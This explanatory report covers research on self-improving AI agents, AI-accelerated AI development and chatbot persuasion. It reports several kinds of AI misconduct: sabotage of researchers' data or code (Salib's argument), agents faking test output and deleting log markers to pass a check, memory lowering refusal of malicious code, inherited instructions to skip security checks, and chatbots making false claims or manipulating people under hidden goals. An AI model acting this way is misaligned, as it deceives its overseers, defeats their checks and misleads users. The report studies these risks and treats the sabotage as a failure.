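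### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI might prefer not to build a successor if it can't be sure what the successor will want. Salib, a law professor, starts from the usual reasons for people to fear a powerful AI: a capable system need not have good goals, almost any goal gives it reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown, and nobody knows how to give it the right goals reliably. These reasons also apply to an AI deciding whether to create a more powerful one.

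The AI could try copying its own goal into the successor, but Salib thinks this would often fail. For example, an AI that makes paper clips might give its successor a copy of its objective function, the formula that scored it in training. If the formula counts only the clips each system makes itself, the two would compete for metal, and the successor would be stronger.

The AI might instead arrange for both systems to serve one shared formula. But an AI can learn a different goal in training from the one in the formula, because it learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a virtual world with more chests than keys. When researchers then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The paper-clip AI may similarly have learned to value bending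 metal. Its successor might find that casting is faster and learn to value casting instead, which would produce more paper clips but not the bending that the first AI valued. The first AI can't copy its learned goal into the successor either, because nobody knows how to find that goal among billions of weights.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself would depend on which ability it gains first: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, or aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks seeing the danger is easiest. Most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could explain it, while few people can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that gained the abilities in that order would stop improving itself at roughly human level until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau there, "at least if AIs have their way".

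At present, companies decide when to train a new model, and they assign AI systems much of the work. An AI that objected would have to refuse the job or sabotage it. Salib concedes that people may push ahead anyway, and suggests that AIs might then corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code. Salib sees this as possible protection for humanity. But an AI that would secretly sabotage a more dangerous successor might do the same to a safer one, so developers would have good reason to treat such sabotage as a serious failure.

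It may also be easier for an AI to pass on its goals than for us to instil ours. We have to express what we want through data and rewards. An AI that only rewrites its scaffold or gets faster hardware keeps the weights that its goals depend on. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but adds that running much faster might give an AI new priorities. Even if the weights have to change, the AI can make a small update to its current ones and compare the result with the old version. This might still go wrong, but the AI would have a better starting point than people do.

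An AI would not need to be certain that its goal would survive a change before making it. In the chess example, suppose a stronger successor would earn 9 if it kept the goal and 1 if it lost it, compared with 6 for no change. The realistic agent should go ahead if it thinks the goal has more than a 62.5% chance of surviving, since 0.625 × 9 + 0.375 × 1 = 6. If it expected its makers to replace it anyway, it should accept worse odds. Salib's argument therefore gives an AI a reason to be careful about changing itself, but only sometimes a reason to refuse to do so.

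The argument also applies only to an AI that has goals and knows that it has them. Salib says it is a serious danger for people to use AI systems without this awareness to improve AI, but sets that case aside. The self-modifying systems that researchers have tested so far look more like that case.

### A coding agent that edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is one of the best-known examples. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. The Darwin version tests how well each rewrite works instead of requiring a proof.

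The process starts with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and shows it records of how it did on earlier tasks. The agent then changes its own scaffold, while the language model's weights stay the same. The new version attempts a set of programming problems, and if it can still edit code, it joins the archive and may be picked in a later round. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems the researchers used from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

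Some agents claimed to have run a program's tests when they had not, and wrote fake test output. The researchers asked the system to fix this. They scored agents with a check that relied on special markers in the logs, and told the agents not to change the markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, so the check no longer found any false claims even though the agent had not solved the problem.

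This is closer to hacking the chessboard than to adopting an easy goal. The edit didn't require any intent to deceive, because the system was selecting for high scores and the edit produced one. The researchers could see what had happened because the edit was readable code and they had kept a record of every version. The check was easy to defeat because it relied on code the agent could edit.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, point out that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without making the system better at improving itself, which recursive self-improvement requires. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that a self-editing agent's scores on coding benchmarks are a poor predictor of how much its descendants will improve. The scores are probably an even poorer predictor of how safe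 the descendants will be, since coding benchmarks don't reward safety.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

An agent can also become less safe without gaming any check. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao, Qihan Ren and colleagues used the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. In one test, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder saved its experience of earlier tasks and consulted it during new ones. With this memory, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, even though its weights had not changed. One plausible explanation is that a memory full of completed tasks made each new request look like another task to complete.

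Several of the same researchers tested newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that add to their own memories and tools. They still found unsafe shortcuts and unsafe reuse of tools at levels they considered non-negligible. An example of such a shortcut is a customer service agent whose memory shows that refunds lead to good ratings, and which might then start offering refunds that nobody asked for. Reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. However, agents that took in posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe, so learning from experience does not always have this effect.

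Changes to the weights can also weaken safety. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of its further training examples were flawed. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training data can make a model less safe. An AI that chose or wrote its own training examples could accidentally cause either problem. In *Research agenda*, Pope tentatively considers it riskier for AIs to improve their training data than their training algorithms, because current models get most of their behaviour from the data. The misevolution results fit this view if we think of a memory as a small set of training examples that the model reads each time it works.

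### What later versions inherit

A bad lesson does more harm if later versions inherit it. Pu and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed certificates. Programs use certificates to check that a website is genuine, and a self-signed one normally fails this check. To get through the tasks, the editing agent added a standing instruction to skip the check.

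Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they had not seen before, and they kept doing so even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. An instruction to skip a security check doesn't necessarily lower an agent's score on clean tasks, so there may have been no pressure to remove it. In this case the change was in the agent's instructions, so a person could at least have read and deleted it.

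Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give an example of how such a change could spread further. Two coding agents find the same way around a permission rule. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a skill, gets high scores with it and uses it again. Developers then train a new model on that agent's work. The shortcut is now in the new model's weights, so deleting the saved skill will not remove it. Gong and colleagues compare this to evolution because agents vary, scores determine which changes survive, and later versions inherit them.

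Reading the training data may not be enough to prevent this. Gong and colleagues cite research in which one model's traits passed to another through generated data that did not visibly contain them. They also cite experiments in which hidden bad behaviour survived later safety training. Safe behaviour can therefore fade while unsafe behaviour persists, depending on what the training and scoring reward.

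### From a few updates to many

These experiments show that several forms of self-modification can weaken safety. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed its scaffold, the misevolution studies changed memories and tools, and Roesner and Kohno studied inherited instructions. The training studies changed weights, though people chose the flawed data. The experiments don't measure how often such failures would occur in ordinary use. Roesner and Kohno planted their tasks, and the memory test used requests for malicious code, which most users never make. A company that reviewed every saved lesson might see far fewer problems.

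The experiments also can't show that a long series of updates would be safe, even if a short one went well. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of destroying some safe behaviour, and nothing ever restores it. The behaviour would survive 20 updates about 82% of the time, so a typical experiment would show no problem, but it would survive 500 updates less than 1% of the time. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, but any single line of descent was shorter because the archive branched.

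This calculation treats the risk from each update as independent, which may be too pessimistic. Christiano argued on Arbital that the failures of related changes tend to be correlated. If only ten large changes mattered, the behaviour would survive about 90% of the time at the same 1% failure rate per change. But an agent that saves lessons every day makes far more than ten changes, even if each is small. Testing also changes the odds, because a developer who catches a failure can go back to an earlier version. The 1% should then represent the chance of a failure that the tests miss, and an agent that can affect its own tests could raise that chance.

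The growth that Tětek and colleagues describe comes from an agent that undervalues distant losses when it chooses how to change itself. None of these experiments tested such an agent, and the losses of safety they recorded have simpler causes, such as a badly designed score or a misleading memory.

Gong and colleagues leave open whether protections that work for one version would still work after a long series of different updates. According to Pu and colleagues, studies of systems that revise their own improvement procedure have looked more closely at gains in ability than at whether safety and human control are maintained. They propose running the old and new procedures from the same starting version, with equal budgets, and comparing the results. To test safety this way, researchers would have to continue both runs through many updates and keep the tests where neither system could edit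 them.

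## How much can AI speed up its own development?

An AI that helps build its successors could leave people less time for safety testing. A company trains a model, and its researchers use the model to write code and run experiments. They find better training methods sooner than they would have on their own, so they can train a stronger model on the same computers. The stronger model then helps them more than the last one did.

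Researchers describe these gains in terms of software efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings, or about one every nine months. People did most of that work, and the pace could change a great deal as AI does more of it.

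### Less time between generations

Suppose a company takes three months to test a new model. If it builds one model a year, it has nine months to investigate any problems and change how it trains the next one. It would lose that time if it built a model every two months, and would be using a model it had not finished testing to help build the next. More testers would help, but some problems appear only after weeks of real use.

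The amount of work to check grows too. In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made more than a billion decisions. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures, describes an automated monitor that flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The most urgent 50 or so go to a person. Most of the others may be harmless, but people at Anthropic already depend on AI to select what they read.

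Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) point out in *How to govern self-improving AI* that safety rules in nuclear power, aviation and finance assume that work moves at a pace people can follow. Much of the disagreement about AI risk may therefore be about speed. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who expect very capable AI soon but don't worry much about it think it will take a long time to transform the world.

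### A simple model of the loop

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that doubling software efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much of it.

If *r* is 2, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, to double efficiency once. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the AI is now doing research twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long. In general, each doubling takes

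2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| | First | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| *r* = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| *r* = 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 39 months |

If the company in the earlier example released a model at each doubling and *r* was 2, its three months of testing would fill the whole fifth interval.

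With *r* at 2, the times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 41 months, after which the model predicts infinite efficiency. No real system could reach that, so *r* would have to fall as the available improvements ran out. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a weaker condition, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no people or computing power. In the simple model, this happens whenever *r* is above 1. They object to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because fully automating research is not enough to guarantee even self-sustaining acceleration.

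AI can still speed up research a great deal if *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.7 and a fixed amount of research effort, the first three doublings of efficiency would take 12, 32 and 87 months. If AI effort grew in step with efficiency, they would take 12, 16 and 22 months. The model leaves out the additional computers companies buy and people they hire, so actual progress could speed up for years even if the loop doesn't sustain itself.

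### Estimating the strength of the loop

Estimating *r* requires knowing how much efficiency and total research have each grown, and outsiders know neither well. If we use the 700-fold gain since 2019, efficiency doubled about 9.5 times. If total research grew 100-fold over the same period, it doubled about 6.6 times, and *r* is about 1.4. If it grew 1,000-fold, *r* is about 0.95. These research totals are invented, but they show how easily an estimate can fall on either side of 1. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of efficiency inside companies among the biggest unknowns, along with how companies divide their research spending between people, data and computing power.

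History gives some reason to expect diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. The studies they cite of software and AI algorithms found that progress in these areas would not accelerate by itself either, leaving aside AI's own help with research.

To include that help, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from the gains that AI engineers report gives an actual figure of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

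That would leave the loop at about 60% of the strength it needs, so each doubling in the simple model would take longer than the last. The 9% relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are often too high. But the figure is an average over the period, and Cunningham and colleagues see evidence that the return has been rising. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

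### Work that AI cannot speed up

Any work that AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The simple model leaves out this limit because it assumes that AI can speed up every part of the work. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, two of which are spent waiting for a training run that AI can't shorten. An AI that did everything else ten times faster would finish in 2.8 weeks, a speed-up of 3.6 times. Even an infinitely fast AI would need the two weeks, so it couldn't make the project more than five times faster.

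Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code. Claude now also reviews proposed changes automatically, and Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site. A company can often remove a bottleneck by giving the work to AI, but here human review was also a safeguard.

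Computing power is the most disputed bottleneck. Researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and many companies spend a large part of their computing power on such experiments. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but a company could only run the same number of experiments, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

How much this matters depends on whether good research can make up for scarce computing power. A team might choose its experiments more carefully, run smaller ones or catch a bug before it ruins a training run. The Cobb-Douglas model, a common assumption in economics, allows this kind of substitution. Under that model, if labour and computing power matter equally and only labour speeds up, research speeds up by the square root of the labour speed-up. The table compares this result with Amdahl's law.

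| Speed-up of research labour | Research speed-up if labour can partly replace computing power | Research speed-up if AI can't affect a fifth of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 4.8 times |

The two assumptions give similar answers for small speed-ups but very different answers for large ones. Measurements of today's research therefore can't easily show which assumption is closer to the truth, even though what happens later depends heavily on it.

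Past progress doesn't settle the question either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software efficiency has improved while computing power was also growing, so nobody has seen how quickly it would improve without that growth. Shortages of electricity or money could slow the growth of computing power. The researchers also list human judgement and high-quality data as possible bottlenecks.

The loop could also improve only the skills that AI research uses. It could then keep running, but its effects outside the company would be smaller.

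### What the companies report

Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's code and has greatly increased the amount produced. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because a line count measures quantity and not quality. Still, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's productivity.

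Staff surveys have a different weakness, which is that the answers can be inaccurate. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed another Anthropic survey, on model use, from the company's February risk report. It found that the results were little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

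Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Because the test is fixed, the results don't depend on anyone's memory or enthusiasm. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training did not become 52 times faster. But the comparison with people is fair for this task, and Claude went from slightly behind a skilled researcher to far ahead in less than a year.

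That test had a fixed target, but researchers also have to decide what to try. Anthropic therefore looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

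These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so an ordinary suggestion might have won. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, but a company that let it make every decision would often replace good choices with worse ones.

In April 2026, Anthropic also described a project in which Claude agents ran the research from start to finish to find out how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer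 cleanly to full-scale models.

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person supervises. This figure is the broadest of several measures that Anthropic presented. To produce it, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated AI's role on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No category reached full autonomy, as IT之家 reports, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

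Since Claude did the rating, it could have overestimated its own role. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI made 26% of the work instant and left the rest unchanged, the whole would get done 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because tasks that AI leads still take time.

OpenAI has published less data that outsiders can compare. Ginns and colleagues cite its statement that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months of 2026. This measures how much work the agents do, so it could rise elevenfold even if much of the additional work had little value.

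### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR has made the most direct outside measurement so far. From August to October 2026, its staff interviewed Anthropic employees and examined internal data on training, benchmarks and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models for the work.

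METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in a year as it had in the previous two.

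The confidence interval does not include all the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

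Acceleration is hard to measure partly because it is a change in slope, and a few recent models can alter the slope a great deal. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's earlier analysis of the same index. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, but if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.28, from 15.7 to 67.4 points. METR had more models to work with, including some that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

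Faster progress doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. Progress has sped up before, when AI did much less of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time that developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nearly all of METR's comparison period comes after that change, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. But another new training method could have had a similar effect in late 2025.

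METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, and progress is now 1.9 times the earlier rate, it would be about 1.2 times that rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the late 2025 acceleration, but it thinks other causes contributed.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also found no bottlenecks holding Anthropic back, which is directly relevant to the dispute over computing power, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks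 too.

METR's judgement is still worth taking seriously because it saw the evidence, described what the redactions concerned, and published criticism of the company that had given it access. According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, with the caveat that the true figure might be higher.

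The measurement also covers only well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. Progress may be slower on work that is harder to specify or grade. For example, METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code changes that passed every test in the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

### How much faster are the researchers?

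To double the pace of AI progress, AI must more than double the speed of researchers, because they are only one input to that progress. Cotra (2026) estimates the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment.

The estimate splits progress in AI models between more computing power for training and better software. If each used to contribute half and the contribution from computing power stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

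Better software in turn requires both researchers and experiments. Under the square-root assumption in the earlier table, labour has to be 4 to 9 times faster for software progress to be 2 to 3 times faster. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, because several months of faster progress will have used up some of the easier ideas. A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and some tasks can't start until others are finished.

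Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the other figure. The agreement is weak support because such reports are unreliable and the other figure depends on many assumptions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a speed-up of about 5 times would be enough to double overall progress. It quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain the company was seeing. Using the survey's figure of 4, the required gain would be about 40 times, which Redwood Research thinks would much more than double progress.

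The difference between Redwood Research's estimate and Anthropic's matters to anyone who uses staff reports to warn of an acceleration. If staff reported a fourfold gain, that would be close to a doubling of progress by Redwood Research's estimate but far from one by Anthropic's.

### When AI might do all the research

Sceptics can fairly object that the work people still do may matter most. Someone has to decide which problems are worth studying, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. As METR understands it, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this could change soon.

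Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from small steps. Researchers enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Great new ideas are years apart. This is a good reason to expect further acceleration, but the remaining human work limits it. If choosing directions takes 5% of the effort and AI can't help with it, research could go at most 20 times faster. If it takes 20%, the limit is 5 times. Either speedup would leave much less time for testing, even though people would still choose what to work on.

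Forecasts of full automation also depend on what the term means. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra's earlier milestone is the point when AI could make some progress without any people, however slowly. When forecasts put full automation only a few years away, using a different definition can double or triple that time.

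| Forecast | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, which Mowshowitz quotes | Continuing Anthropic's trend in AI-led research | Nearly full automation by the end of 2027 |
| Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes* | A model with eight parameters, from February 2026 | 99% automation in about 2032 |

Todd's forecast extrapolates a trend that was close to zero in February 2026. A trend can rise quickly while AI takes over the tasks easiest to describe and check, then slow down on the rest. But recent forecasts have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

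Fast progress inside an AI company does not necessarily change the outside world as quickly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate with Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI has to learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations. That takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. He expected the effects to arrive gradually over decades, with warning signs along the way. Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to build better AI, so that outsiders would see little until a very capable system appeared.

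They agreed on an observation that could help settle the matter. Cotra asked whether Narayanan would change his mind if he learned that companies were letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move significant amounts of money. Narayanan said that would be very strong evidence, and he supported measuring how companies use AI internally. Anthropic's 2026 figures are a start, but they cover research work and don't show whether AI has such authority over money and staff.

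## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

Outsiders can measure persuasion more easily than AI's part in its own development. They can ask volunteers for an opinion, have them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the chatbot group's average ends at 60 and the control group's at 50, the effect is 10 points. This does not mean that 10% of people would vote differently, because everyone may have moved slightly or a few people may have changed their minds completely.

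### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The average version tested had a persuasive effect of 9.4 points.

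Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Among models given the same further training, using ten times as much computing power added about 1.8 points. Differences in that further training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points even though they were probably the same size, so a developer who judged persuasiveness by size would have missed the difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added only about 0.6 points to the persuasive effect of the leading commercial models, but it raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away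 from people who want to misuse it.

Personalisation made less difference than many people had feared. Telling the model about the participant increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But in the British study, the models had only the participant's opinion, the reasons for it and, in some cases, nine other facts such as age and party. A company with years of someone's private conversations would have far more information to use.

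The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims also became less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

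The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors may increase when a model produces many claims quickly, but they still mislead the people who believe them. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

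### Voters and candidates

People may hold firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about a detail of policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots that promoted candidates before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The AI was told to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences.

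The conversations took about six minutes. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters shifted by almost four points out of 100 when the chatbot supported the candidate they opposed, and shifted little when they already agreed with it. The four-point shift is smaller than most of the effects on policy opinions, but large for a presidential race. Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads* reports that it was about four times the effect of a typical advertisement, and that the effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

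Facts again worked better than talking about the candidates' personalities. The chatbots also made false claims despite instructions to be truthful, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. It is unclear which way this would bias the results. A warning might put people on their guard, but people who had agreed to a political conversation may also have listened more carefully than most voters would.

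### AI against paid and professional persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz, mostly of questions with known answers, to avoid the problem of measuring opinions. Their main experiment had 1,242 participants. Some earned money for answering correctly, and others for persuading a quiz taker to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. In at least a third of cases, the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the share of answers that quiz takers got right.

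| Who the quiz taker talked to | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% |
| A paid person | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude was better than people at helping and at misleading. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than people only at misleading.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. Quiz takers who remained confident in the right answer when Claude argued for a wrong one followed its later advice less often (61% of the time, down from 73%). Quiz takers did not become more suspicious of human persuaders in the same way. People can apparently learn to distrust an AI they catch giving bad advice, but in politics they may not find out that the advice was bad.

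Liu and colleagues' study included no professional persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, as well as canvassers from a fundraising company. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary volunteers.

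Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at key moments in their own conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, though this improvement could have been due to chance. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to about 50 words at a time and made it take a minute and a half to reply. Without these limits, it wrote almost 300 words in under a second.

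This suggests that the AI won by saying more, not by understanding people better. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. Participants also couldn't tell which persuaders were unreliable. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. Limiting the length and speed of replies might reduce an AI's influence, but it would also make the AI less useful for most other work.

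### Manipulation attempts and their success

These experiments mainly measured persuasion with factual claims, true or false, on paid volunteers who talked for a few minutes. They don't show how much more influence an AI would have if it manipulated people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with 10,101 people (3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India).

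Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They gave an initial view and then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards. The AI always had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to prefer the riskier fund. One version was also told to use manipulative techniques. The other was told only to pursue the goal without deceiving the person or inventing information. The cards favoured one side too, so the experiment did not compare the AI with neutral information.

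Afterwards, participants could act on their views. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the investment task, they could put a small bonus into their chosen strategy. In the health task, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were all fictional, but participants did not learn this until the end.

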